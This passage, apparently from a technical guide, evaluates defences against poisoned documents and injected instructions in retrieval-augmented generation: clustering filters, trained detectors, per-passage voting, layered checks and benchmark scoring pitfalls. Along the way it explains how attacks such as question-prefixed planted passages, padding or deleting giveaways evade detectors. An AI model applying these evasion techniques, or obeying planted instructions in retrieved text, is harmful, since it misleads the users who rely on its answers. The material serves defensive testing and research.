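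TrustRAG relies on planted passages resembling each other. An attacker who writes five passages giving the same false answer to one question usually produces five similar embeddings. TrustRAG uses K-means clustering to divide the retrieved passages into two groups, placing each passage in the group whose average embedding is closest to its own. It treats a very dense group as suspicious and measures how many words its passages share. If they share few, the group probably includes harmless passages, and TrustRAG keeps it.

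A single planted passage therefore gets through this stage by design. In the second stage, the generator produces information about the question from its training and compares it with the remaining passages. It then discards passages that conflict or are irrelevant, and answers from whichever source it rates as more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested the defence's two stages on HotpotQA, using a 12-billion-parameter Mistral generator and one PoisonedRAG passage per question. The attack succeeded on 68% of questions with no defence, 54% with the first stage alone and 13% with both. Without an attack, accuracy was 78% with or without the full defence.

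Most of the protection in this test came from the generator's own knowledge. Without retrieval, it answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions and 70% of those from Natural Questions. It has no such knowledge of a private travel policy, so the second stage would have nothing reliable to compare with a planted deadline. A tester should therefore try TrustRAG on questions that the generator can't answer without documents. The first stage could also remove genuine documents from a company's files, where five versions of one policy would form a dense group of similarly worded texts.

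Si and colleagues make a similar criticism, that filtering by clusters discards useful passages. Their SeCon-RAG removes a document only if both clustering and a second check flag it. In the second check, a language model extracts the people and things a document mentions, its purpose and the relations it describes, then compares them with a few hand-verified documents. Requiring both flags saves more harmless documents, but a planted one survives if either check misses it. Anyone rebuilding SeCon-RAG should also check its clustering rule, because the printed formula flags documents far from the centre of a cluster, while the text says the method removes those packed tightly around it.

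### A small trained detector

A trained detector classifies passages by their content. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, built one with about 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a company's own hardware. It reads the user's question together with the retrieved text because the same words can be harmless in one context and an attack in another. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in the manual for a disk utility but not in a news story.

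A larger model wrote 5,233 training and test examples, and a third model from a different family relabelled them without access to the original labels. The two sets of labels matched for 95% of the examples. The table shows results for 659 test examples with matching labels.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rai's detector | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
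| Prompt-Guard-86M (Meta) | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Keyword rules | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 43.7% | 45.9% |

The share of attacks a defence catches means little without its false-positive rate. Prompt-Guard-86M caught nine attacks in ten but also flagged most of the harmless text, including ordinary documentation and how-to guides.

The comparison gives Rai's detector an advantage, because its training and test examples came from the same source and shared some attack templates. The other detectors had no training on those examples. They also received the retrieved text without the question, but that probably made little difference, because Rai's detector still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless examples when he removed the question from its input.

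If a system checks five chunks separately for each question, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% per chunk gives about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.974⁵), assuming the errors are independent. The detector also takes 293 to 404 milliseconds per request, depending on the software that runs it, but Rai's target was under 100 milliseconds.

The detector caught two of 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, or 0.7%. The same model caught 14.3% before its training. Rai considers such passages outside the detector's scope because they contain no instructions. That is reasonable, but a company that installs the detector still needs another defence against false information, such as a false deadline.

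### Answering from each passage separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, took a different approach. Their defence, RobustRAG, doesn't try to recognise hostile passages and instead limits how much any one passage can affect the answer. The version for short answers has four steps:

1. The generator answers the question from each passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
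2. The software extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a keyword within an answer doesn't raise its count.
3. It discards keywords whose count is below a threshold, which is lower when few passages yield an answer.
4. The generator answers the question again from the remaining keywords, without the passages.

In this example, the retriever returns ten passages about train fares, and the threshold is three. Seven passages support "30 days", two support "14 days" and one yields no answer.

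Now one hostile passage enters the top ten and pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine one. In the worst case, that was one of the seven, so "30 days" still has a count of six. If the hostile passage supports "90 days", that keyword has a count of one and the software discards it. If it supports "14 days" instead, that count rises from two to three. The final prompt can therefore contain either "30 days" alone or both "30 days" and "14 days". The tester runs the generator on both lists. If the generator answers correctly both times, no single hostile passage can make the answer wrong.

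This is a certificate of robustness for one question, and it holds only if the generator always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The tester also has to know the correct answer, so the method can measure robustness on a test set but can't certify an answer to a live question.

The guarantee weakens as the share of hostile passages grows. The next table assumes that the hostile passages displace as many of the passages that support "30 days" as possible.

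| Hostile passages out of ten | Lowest count for "30 days" | Highest count for "90 days" | Can "90 days" reach the final prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes, beside "30 days" |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes, beside "30 days" |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | Yes, without "30 days" |

With three hostile passages the certificate fails, because the generator may receive both deadlines and can't tell from a list of keywords which is right. In the main PoisonedRAG experiment, five planted texts could fill all five places, leaving no genuine passages. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of defence can work only when useful genuine passages outnumber hostile ones, and they mainly study one hostile passage in ten. A staff handbook that states the deadline only once doesn't meet that condition even if an attacker plants just one document.

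On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and Xiang and colleagues could certify 38%. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly and had no certified answers. The 38% is a minimum for accuracy under attack, since an answer without a certificate may still survive every attack that anyone tries. Against PoisonedRAG and indirect injection, the defence cut the attacks' success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

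Zhou and colleagues found a larger drop in clean accuracy, the share of correct answers when there is no attack. With the 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, RobustRAG lowered it from 78% to 54% on HotpotQA, from 69% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 72% on MS MARCO. The drop was largest on HotpotQA because its questions require combining passages, which RobustRAG processes separately. Putting several passages in each group would help, but it would leave fewer groups to outvote one containing a malicious passage. Zhou and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, so they may not have used the best RobustRAG settings for these datasets.

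Keywords also leave out much of what a long answer needs. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write biographies and GPT-4o grade them out of 100. The average grade was 81 with ordinary RAG and 61 with the keyword version of RobustRAG. Xiang and colleagues offer another version for long texts, which adds up the next-token probabilities that the generator produces from each passage. When no token has a clear lead, the generator uses the one it would have produced without any passages.

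### Giving reliable sources more weight

ReliabilityRAG, a defence by Shen and colleagues, also begins with a separate answer from each document. A small model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers. ReliabilityRAG looks for the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another and passes those documents to the generator in full, which avoids RobustRAG's loss of detail. With GPT-4o-mini, the biographies scored 80 without an attack, almost the same as with ordinary RAG.

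If two sets are equally large, the software chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1 and 2 give 30 days and documents 3 and 4 give 90, the generator receives documents 1 and 2.

Checking every possible set is practical for up to about 20 documents. For longer lists, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 samples of two documents each, choosing high-ranked documents more often, and looks for agreement among their answers. The table shows accuracy on RealtimeQA with 50 documents and a Mistral generator with 7 billion parameters. One document, at the rank shown, contained an injected instruction.

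| Defence | No attack | Rank 1 | Rank 25 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 51% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 72% | 54% | 68% | 72% |

ReliabilityRAG lost 18 points when the hostile document ranked first and none when it ranked last. The attack success rate fell from about 22% at rank 1 to 1% at rank 50. RobustRAG had a lower attack success rate at rank 1 because it gives the top document no extra weight. When the planted document stated a falsehood instead of an instruction, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was 66%, 69% and 72% at the three ranks, so it defends against an attack that Rai's detector misses.

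The paper also proves a guarantee for the version that checks every set. If at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and the contradiction model makes few enough errors, the chance of selecting a hostile document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. The proof applies when the number of documents is "large enough", so it gives no figure for a list of ten documents.

In Shen and colleagues' example for the sampling version, hostile documents hold 10% of the weight, so a sample of two documents is clean with probability 0.9², or 0.81. The probability that at least half of the 20 samples are clean is then at least 97.9%. Under the weights in the experiment, the first of 50 documents holds almost exactly 10%, so the example also describes a hostile document at rank 1. Yet in the experiment, a hostile document at rank 1 ended up in the selected set for 61% of RealtimeQA questions.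 The main reason is probably that only 26% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer. The system drops samples that yield no answer, so the hostile document appears in a larger share of those that remain.

In another test with ten documents and the same generator, Shen and colleagues reversed the result of each contradiction check with a probability of 50%. Accuracy fell from 68% to 55% with the hostile document at rank 1 and from 60% to 51% at rank 10. They describe this as graceful degradation, but a check that is wrong half the time provides no information, and accuracy at rank 10 was still far above the undefended system's 12%. Much of the benefit must therefore come from other steps, such as dropping documents without an answer and passing on only some of the rest.

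The argument for trusting rank depends on the decades search engines have spent making it hard for spammers to reach the top. It doesn't apply to a plain embedding retriever, which ranks texts by similarity to the question. PoisonedRAG raises a text's similarity by starting it with the question, so ReliabilityRAG could favour the attacker's text. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues reordered the search results with an open reranker instead of using Google's ranking. For company files, they suggest other signals, such as the author's seniority or the date of the last update. A tester has to check whether an attacker could forge the signal the system uses.

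ReliabilityRAG raised the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with ten documents and from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds with 50. Generating the separate answers took most of the added time. The defence also assumes that genuine documents agree, which may be false when a question is disputed or when a company has different policies for staff and contractors.

### Separating instructions from data

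A developer can also try to stop the generator from following instructions in retrieved text. The method with the least overhead is to mark the text, as spotlighting did in the email challenge. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* uses tags to mark the developer's prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's message, and adds a rule that only the developer's prompt can set policy. The tags and rule, combined with a simple scan of each chunk for suspicious phrases, lowered the average attack success rate on three models from 71.4% to 51.8%, with a false-positive rate of 1.3%. The tags add almost no processing time.

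Training can make a model more likely to respect such marks. StruQ puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate marked fields and trains the model to follow only the prompt. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to an injected prompt, rewarding the response that ignores the injection over the one that obeys it. Both require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a closed model depends on its supplier for this training.

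Neither StruQ nor SecAlign is designed to stop false statements, and their success against familiar attacks may not last. The optimised jamming strings got past StruQ, and many of the emails from the challenge got past a SecAlign model.

### Limiting what the system may do

The remaining option is to assume that the generator will sometimes obey a planted instruction and to limit the damage. In the EchoLeak case, if Copilot's software had refused to load outside web addresses automatically, nothing would have been sent out by that route even if the generator had followed the malicious email. Likewise, an email assistant that has read outside text could require the user's approval before writing to a new address.

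A stricter design is type-directed privilege separation. One model reads the untrusted text and can pass only values of fixed types, such as numbers or dates, to a second model that has access to tools. An injected instruction, such as one to email a stranger, therefore can't reach the second model.

These limits don't depend on recognising the attack, so new wording doesn't weaken them. They do make the assistant less useful. To answer a supplier's email, it has to act on outside text, and free text can't pass through a field for numbers. The limits also don't protect the employee with the train fare, because "90" is a valid number of days. A tester should run ordinary tasks under the limits and count how many fail or stop for approval, then check the log of tool calls for anything that got through under attack. The log also matters for RobustRAG, because its certificate covers only the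 final answer. The generator still reads the hostile passage on its own and could act on it if it has tools at that point.

### Putting defences in layers

The layered framework adds two stages to the tags and the chunk scan. Before retrieval, it checks the user's message with a list of known attack patterns and a trained classifier. After generation, it checks the response for signs of a successful attack, such as text copied from the hidden prompt. The figures in the table are averages for GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

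| Active layers | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| Input check | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Tags and chunk scan | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output check | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Tags, chunk scan and output check | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The paper says that the layers together do more than the sum of their separate effects, but in its table the separate reductions add up to 79.6 percentage points and the full framework achieved only 60.1. A fairer comparison is with layers that fail independently, which would let about 17% of attacks past all three, so the 11.3% that got through is still a good result.

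The full framework's false-positive rate of 4.8% is hard to believe. A harmless question counts as a false positive if any layer blocks or alters it, so adding layers can't lower the rate unless the settings change. The input check alone had a rate of 5.1%, so the full framework's rate should be at least that high. The paper attributes the drop to the tags stopping some attacks before they reach the output check, but that can't affect questions that contain no attack. The test set also had only 224 harmless questions, so a rate of 4.8% means about 11 errors.

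The added delay was small, with a median of 61.2 milliseconds. Of the 32 attacks that succeeded, 12 used new phrasing that the input check missed, and 8 were retrieved documents that implied an instruction without stating it as a command.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Xiang and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks have repeatedly disproved the robustness claims of published defences, so they prove a guarantee instead of relying on the attacks they tried. A low success rate for attacks written before the defence existed shows only that the defence stops those attacks. Neither Rai's evaluation nor that of the layered framework included an adaptive attacker, and both papers acknowledge the gap.

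Shen and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to get past their contradiction check. With the hostile document at rank 1, ReliabilityRAG selected it for 72% of questions, up from 61% under the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, however. The altered document was less persuasive and did less harm than the original even in an undefended system. With the document at rank 50, undefended accuracy was 33% under the adaptive attack and 9% under the ordinary one. Shen and colleagues compare this loss of strength to a tax on attacks that have to evade a defence. They tried only one such attack, though, and say others could do better.

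This is also the defenders' general reply to the adaptive-attack objection. Each layer adds a condition that the planted text has to meet, and meeting all of them takes more attempts and may make the text less effective. The email challenge supports this argument, since far fewer teams beat all the defences at once than beat the text classifier alone. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts is also easier to notice if someone monitors the logs.

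But layers make an attack harder only if at least one of them addresses it. All three stages of the layered framework check mainly for instructions or their effects, so a document that merely states a 90-day deadline could pass through all of them on the first attempt. Checking the document against others or restricting who can edit the travel policy would add more protection against this attack than another injection detector.

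## Scoring the results

A defence can look useless or highly effective on the same saved answers, depending on how the tester counts them. Two preprints from October 2026 give examples, one about defences that change the system's answers and one about filters that block passages.

### Four runs of every question

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran each question four times, on a clean and a poisoned corpus, with the defence off and on. The question, the attacker's chosen answer, the generator and its settings stayed the same. They call a response target-positive if it gives the attacker's chosen answer under the scoring rule in use. Four figures follow, each a share of all questions:

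- Prevented: on the poisoned corpus, the response is target-positive with the defence off but not with it on.
- Introduced: on the poisoned corpus, the response is target-positive with the defence on but not with it off.
- Net reduction = prevented − introduced.
- Clean-target change = target-positive responses on the clean corpus with the defence on − those with it off.

If the travel assistant says "90 days" only after the company installs a filter, that is an introduced failure.

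Dahal and Xiong used PoisonedRAG's planted passages, 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and Llama-3-8B as the main generator. The retriever returned five passages. They first applied the usual scoring rule, under which a response is target-positive if it contains the attacker's answer as a string. TrustRAG filters passages and checks them against the generator's own knowledge. The table shows how many of its responses were target-positive on HotpotQA with one planted passage.

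| Corpus | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 target-positive responses and introduced 20 others, so the net reduction was zero. The clean-target change was +12. Response length may explain part of that increase, because a long response is more likely to contain any given string, and TrustRAG's responses had a median length of about 170 words in a related test.

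The attack caused some, but not all, of the 60 target-positive responses in the undefended system. In 14 cases, the same question also got a target-positive response on the clean corpus. Of the other 46 responses, 45 stopped being target-positive when Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passage and ran the generator again.

Dahal and Xiong advise against measuring the attack's effect only by subtracting the clean figure from the poisoned one. The difference is 43 with the defence off and 31 with it on, but this apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from TrustRAG's worse result on the clean corpus.

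They also argue that attack success rates hide introduced failures, which is true of only some evaluations. If a tester calculates the rate over all questions with and without the defence, the difference already equals the net reduction. In the TrustRAG example, both rates are 60%, so the difference is zero. *GuardRAG* (2026) calculates the rate over all questions. *InceptionRAG* (2026), which proposes an attack, saves computing time by applying defences only to attacks that succeeded without one. In the TrustRAG example, a tester using that method would run 60 questions and find 40 still target-positive, so the defence would appear to have stopped a third of the attacks. The tester would never run the 20 questions on which TrustRAG introduced a target-positive response.

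With five planted passages, TrustRAG cut target-positive responses from 96 to 32, preventing 65 and introducing one. Its clustering stage has more to detect with five passages than with fewer.

### Mentioning an answer and endorsing it

String matching doesn't distinguish between mentioning an answer and endorsing it, so Dahal and Xiong examined all 40 HotpotQA questions on which TrustRAG had changed the result. They confirmed 16 of the 20 failures that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 that it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, the response with TrustRAG mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected the evidence for it.

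They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. They didn't tell the judge which defence had produced the response, and they let it reply that it was uncertain. The table shows results for the corpora poisoned with one planted passage, using 100 questions per dataset.

| Dataset and defence | Contains the attacker's answer | Endorses it | Uncertain |
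|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, none | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| HotpotQA, cautionary prompt | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| Natural Questions, none | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions, KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| Natural Questions, cautionary prompt | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 46 | 7 | 11 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG had no net effect under string matching but cut endorsements from 35 to 11. Even if all ten uncertain TrustRAG responses were endorsements and none of the undefended system's uncertain responses were, the count would still fall from 35 to 21.

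The judge found a reduction of 24, while the manual check implies only 10 (16 − 6). The manual check covered only questions whose string-match result changed. On another 40 questions, the response contained the attacker's answer both with and without TrustRAG, and some of those responses may have changed from endorsing it to rejecting it.

The scoring rule also changed which defence looked better on Natural Questions. KeywordAgg, an adaptation of the keyword version of RobustRAG, did better than TrustRAG under string matching (42 against 46, where lower is better) but worse under the judge (20 against 7).

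The cautionary prompt, which told the generator to be careful about unreliable evidence, raised endorsements from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. String matching showed smaller increases. On the clean HotpotQA corpus, the same prompt reduced string matches from 17 to 4, so someone who tested only on the clean corpus would have concluded that the prompt helped.

Fewer endorsements don't necessarily mean more useful answers. The judge couldn't determine whether TrustRAG's response was correct for 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions, compared with 80 for the undefended system. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether employees would still get the right deadline. In an extreme example from *TRIS* (2026), RobustRAG had an attack success rate of 1.0% on HotpotQA but an accuracy of 5.0%. *TRIS* attributes this to an aggressive setting and doesn't treat it as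 a fair measure of RobustRAG.

These results come from small samples. TrustRAG's net reduction was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −12 to 13 percentage points, so the defence could have been moderately helpful or harmful. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defences to a common system, so the original software may produce different figures.

### Checking the judge

String matching can also miss successful attacks. If the attacker's target answer is "90 days" and the assistant's answer is "three months", the strings don't match. *InceptionRAG* reduces this problem by adding paraphrases of the attacker's answer to the list of matches. In *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), a model judge gave higher attack success rates than string matching on HotpotQA and Natural Questions but lower rates on TriviaQA. A tester therefore can't convert one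 kind of score into the other with a fixed correction.

A model judge makes errors too, so its labels need checking against human ones. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), three researchers labelled 100 responses from each of three datasets. On HotpotQA, the judge agreed with the majority of the researchers on 93 responses. But the researchers had counted 75 of the attacks as successful, so a judge that always answered "success" would have matched them on 75.

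Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that could arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge labelled 78 attacks successful and the humans 75. If they had assigned those labels independently, they would have agreed on 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.25 = 64% of responses. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

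Dahal and Xiong checked their judge against their own labels on 100 responses, deliberately including many difficult ones. Five responses had no defined target. The judge was uncertain about 26 of the other 95 and matched the human endorsement labels on 64 of the remaining 69 (κ = 0.74). Kappa was only 0.40 for correctness, even when the judge gave a definite answer. The judge's labels are therefore reasonable evidence about endorsement but weak evidence about accuracy.

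*Cordon-MAS* (2026) reports better agreement (98 out of 100) for a judge that labels each response as endorsing the false claim, rejecting it, or being unclear. In both disagreements, the judge counted a hedged mention as an endorsement. Such errors make an attack look slightly more successful than it was.

A tester should also save complete responses so that someone can score them again. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's software saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final response. When they recovered the full text, the number of HotpotQA responses containing the attacker's answer rose from 23 to 60 with one planted passage, and from 26 to 91 with five.

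### A detector that fails when the attacker plants more

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the similarity scores of the retrieved passages look unusual. They used clean questions to set each detector's threshold at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The table shows how many target-positive responses the score-gap detector stopped.

| Dataset | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
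|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

A single planted passage that begins with the user's question probably scores well above the four genuine passages beside it. With five planted on HotpotQA, all five retrieved passages were the attacker's, leaving no genuine ones for comparison. Changing the threshold didn't help, since even with a false-positive rate of about 20%, none of the six detectors stopped more than 4 of the 96 responses. Results were similar with a second generator, Mistral-7B, where the score-gap detector stopped 78 of 80 responses with one planted passage on HotpotQA and 0 of 100 with five.

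A report that tested only one planted passage would have called this detector nearly perfect.

### Ranking well and deciding well

Many detectors give each passage a suspicion score and block those above a threshold. AUROC, which the GGPP researchers used to evaluate their probes, measures only how well the scores rank the passages:

AUROC = (pairs in which the planted passage scores higher) / (all pairs of one planted and one harmless passage)

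An AUROC of 1 means that every planted passage scores above every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5. A tie between a planted passage and a harmless one counts as half a correct ranking.

Suppose four harmless passages score 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, two planted ones score 0.80 and 0.90, and the detector blocks anything above 0.50. The planted passage scores higher in all eight pairs of one planted and one harmless passage, so AUROC is 1. The detector also blocks both planted passages.

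The attacker rewrites the two malicious passages, and their scores fall to 0.15 and 0.30. The malicious passage still scores higher than the harmless one in seven of the eight pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875, but the detector now misses both malicious passages. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 would catch them but would also block one in four harmless passages. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't be used to judge whether the company chose a good one.

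For the score-gap detector on HotpotQA, AUROC fell from 0.999 with one planted passage to 0.46 with five. A detector based on the lowest retrieval score fell to 0.000, meaning it ranked every poisoned set of passages as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing its rule would have given a perfect score, but Dahal and Xiong refused because that would tune the detector on the attack it was meant to detect.

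### The question inside the planted passage

The target question at the start of each PoisonedRAG passage also makes the passage easy to spot, because genuine documents rarely contain a user's question word for word. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found the question in all 500 planted passages from one published evaluation and in none of its 9,500 clean ones. A detector can therefore do well on such a benchmark just by recognising the question.

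They tested a detector that did little more than this. On Natural Questions, it caught every planted passage and flagged 2.5% of the harmless ones. When they deleted only the question from the planted passages, it missed 88% of them.

They made the same change to test their re-implementation of RAGuard, a published filter. (Two other works have the same name.) RAGuard compares how predictable different parts of a passage are to a language model, and measures the passage's similarity to the question. Kumar and Sahaym also trained their own detector and tested it on short planted passages in a medical corpus, then padded those passages to the length of genuine ones with shuffled, meaningless words. The table gives the results.

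| Detector and planted passages | AUROC | Missed at its own threshold | Harmless passages flagged | Missed at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard, with the question | 0.953 | 19.1% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| RAGuard, without the question | 0.758 | 76.3% | 6.1% | 79.6% |
| Own detector, short passages | 1.000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own detector, padded passages | 0.953 | 98.6% | 0% | 32.1% |

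RAGuard with the question and Kumar and Sahaym's detector with padded passages both had an AUROC of 0.953, but one missed about a fifth of the planted passages and the other missed nearly all of them.

A new threshold would fix much of the second failure, because most padded passages still scored above most harmless ones. The detector had learned to treat short passages as suspicious, so padding lowered their scores. A different type of model trained on the same features missed no padded passages, so the fault was specific to one model. For RAGuard without the question, the ranking was poor, so a new threshold would not have helped much.

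Deleting the question also makes a planted passage less likely to be retrieved. In Kumar and Sahaym's corpus of 24,295 documents, 93% of the shortened passages reached the retriever's top ten, compared with 99% of the originals. They acknowledge that fewer would reach it in a corpus of millions. The original PoisonedRAG experiments used a corpus of that size, and leaving out the question halved the share of retrieved passages that were planted on Natural Questions. An attacker may accept that loss to get past a filter, so a tester should measure retrieval and detection on the same edited passages.

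The question mattered less to TrustRAG's clustering stage, which looks for passages that resemble one another. Given five planted and five clean passages, the released software removed 99.6% of the planted ones with the question and 98.0% without it. When Kumar and Sahaym gave it only the five highest-ranked passages, all five were planted for 86 of 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99.0% of the planted passages in this test, but for 84 questions it removed every passage, leaving the generator no documents to answer from.

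Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. At least eight used planted passages that contained the question, and five used passages with another giveaway, such as unusual length or repetition. In one of those five, every clean passage was 100 words long and the planted ones were 119 to 162, so classifying passages by word count gave an AUROC of 0.999.

Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence used. The survey's table has a plain "no" for only ten, so the twelve must include two borderline cases, and counting them may be debatable. One is RobustRAG, which isn't a detector. Only one of the 21 evaluations reported a ranking measure such as AUROC, so missing false-positive rates are a more common problem in this literature than misleading AUROCs.

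The detection results also have limits. Kumar and Sahaym used 40 test questions per corpus, one embedding model and no reranker, and they re-implemented seven of the published defences. Re-implementations are easy to get wrong. In an earlier draft, their version of a detector called DRS blocked 94.5% of clean medical passages. After they corrected a calibration error, it blocked 3.5%.

### Choosing a threshold in advance

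An injection detector, like the GGPP probes, can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89.3% of one detector's alarms would be correct if one in 10 inputs were attacks, but only 7.0% if one in 1,000 were. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring this effect as a common pitfall in security research.

Lowering the false-positive rate usually means missing more attacks. In *PromptShield* (2025), a detector called PromptGuard caught 22.8% of attacks while blocking about 3% of harmless inputs. With a threshold that blocked at most 1% of harmless inputs, it caught 12.8% of attacks. In Rai's test, what appears to be the same detector caught a much larger share of attacks and also blocked a much larger share of harmless inputs. A detector's error rates on one collection of text may therefore be a poor guide to its error rates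 on another, so a company should measure them on its own questions and documents.

The tester also has to choose the threshold before seeing the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets it on the same harmless examples it uses for scoring, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates detectors of jailbreak attempts, sets the threshold on one group of real users' prompts and measures the false-positive rate on another. The false-positive rate on new data can differ considerably from the rate the threshold was set to produce. Kumar and Sahaym set DRS to flag 1% of clean passages, but it flagged an average of 10.3% across their four corpora. They had calibrated it on passages from only 20 questions, and a small sample gives a poor estimate of how high the most unusual harmless passages will score.

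### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to judge a test of a RAG defence:

- The number of planted passages per question and the value of k. At least one test should have enough planted passages to fill all k places.
- How many planted passages contain the target question word for word, and how their lengths compare with those of genuine passages. The tester should repeat the test without each giveaway.
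- Recall at k for the planted passages, measured again after every edit to them.
- The number of target-positive responses in each of the four runs, with the prevented and introduced cases listed separately.
- The scoring rule, with separate counts for mentions, endorsements and uncertain cases. If a model did the scoring, the report should give its agreement with human labels.
- Correct answers and refusals on the clean corpus, with the defence off and on.
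- For a detector, the share of planted passages it missed and the share of harmless passages it blocked, both at the threshold the company will use, and the data used to set that threshold. AUROC can accompany these figures but can't replace them. Comparisons between detectors should use the same false-positive rate.
- The number of questions and a confidence interval for each main result. If several questions share planted passages, as in Dahal and Xiong's experiment, the calculation has to treat them as a group, because their results aren't independent.
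- Whether the tester ran the defence's original software or a re-implementation, and which version.

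## Choosing among the published benchmarks

The published benchmarks are reusable sets of questions and hostile texts. They measure different weaknesses: sensitivity to wording, retrieving planted text, following instructions in that text, and accepting false statements in it. RARE measures sensitivity to wording, and LLMail-Inject mainly measures whether a model follows planted instructions.

Seven other benchmarks use hostile text. The broadest is RAG Security Bench (RSB), which compares 13 attacks and seven defences. It comes from *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from DEJA's. PoisonArena, from *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), makes attackers compete for the same question. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil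 Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses groups of planted passages that seem to confirm one another. *SafeRAG* (2025) covers four kinds of unwanted text, including advertising.

The remaining three benchmarks use instructions as attacks. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents OpenRAG-Soc, which hides the instructions in web pages. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) offers 847 test cases for RAG agents. BIPIA, from 2023, is the oldest of the seven benchmarks.

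| Benchmark | Hostile text | Does retrieval run? | Models and defences | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSB | False statements, instructions, text that causes refusals | Yes | GPT-4o-mini, and ten models in a side test; seven defences | Retrieval, obedience, belief |
| PoisonArena | Texts promoting rival false answers | Yes | Several models up to Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5; three defences | Retrieval, belief, some wording |
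| Sybil benchmark | Six differently worded passages with one false answer | Only reranking tests the planted text | Five models; duplicate filters | Belief |
| SafeRAG | Repetition, contradictions, advertising, text that causes refusals | Yes, with injection at later stages too | 14 system components | Retrieval, belief |
| OpenRAG-Soc | Instructions hidden in web pages | Yes | Four open models; page cleaning and a citation rule | Retrieval, obedience |
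| 847 cases | Instructions | No, each case supplies the text | Seven models from 2023; three layers | Obedience |
| BIPIA | Instructions in outside content | No | 25 models; boundary markers and reminders | Obedience |

### RSB and the amount of correct text

RSB's default system uses the Contriever embedding model, retrieves the five most similar passages and answers with GPT-4o-mini, which also judges whether each answer is correct and whether the attack succeeded. RSB includes five existing datasets and two larger versions of each, made by adding more passages that contain the correct answers. Each type of attack has 100 target questions per dataset.

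The larger versions produced the most useful result. The table gives success rates for some of the attacks on Natural Questions. AgentPoison makes the system refuse any question that contains a trigger phrase.

| Attack | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Planted instruction, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, AK version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
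| Jamming instruction | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 5% | 3% |

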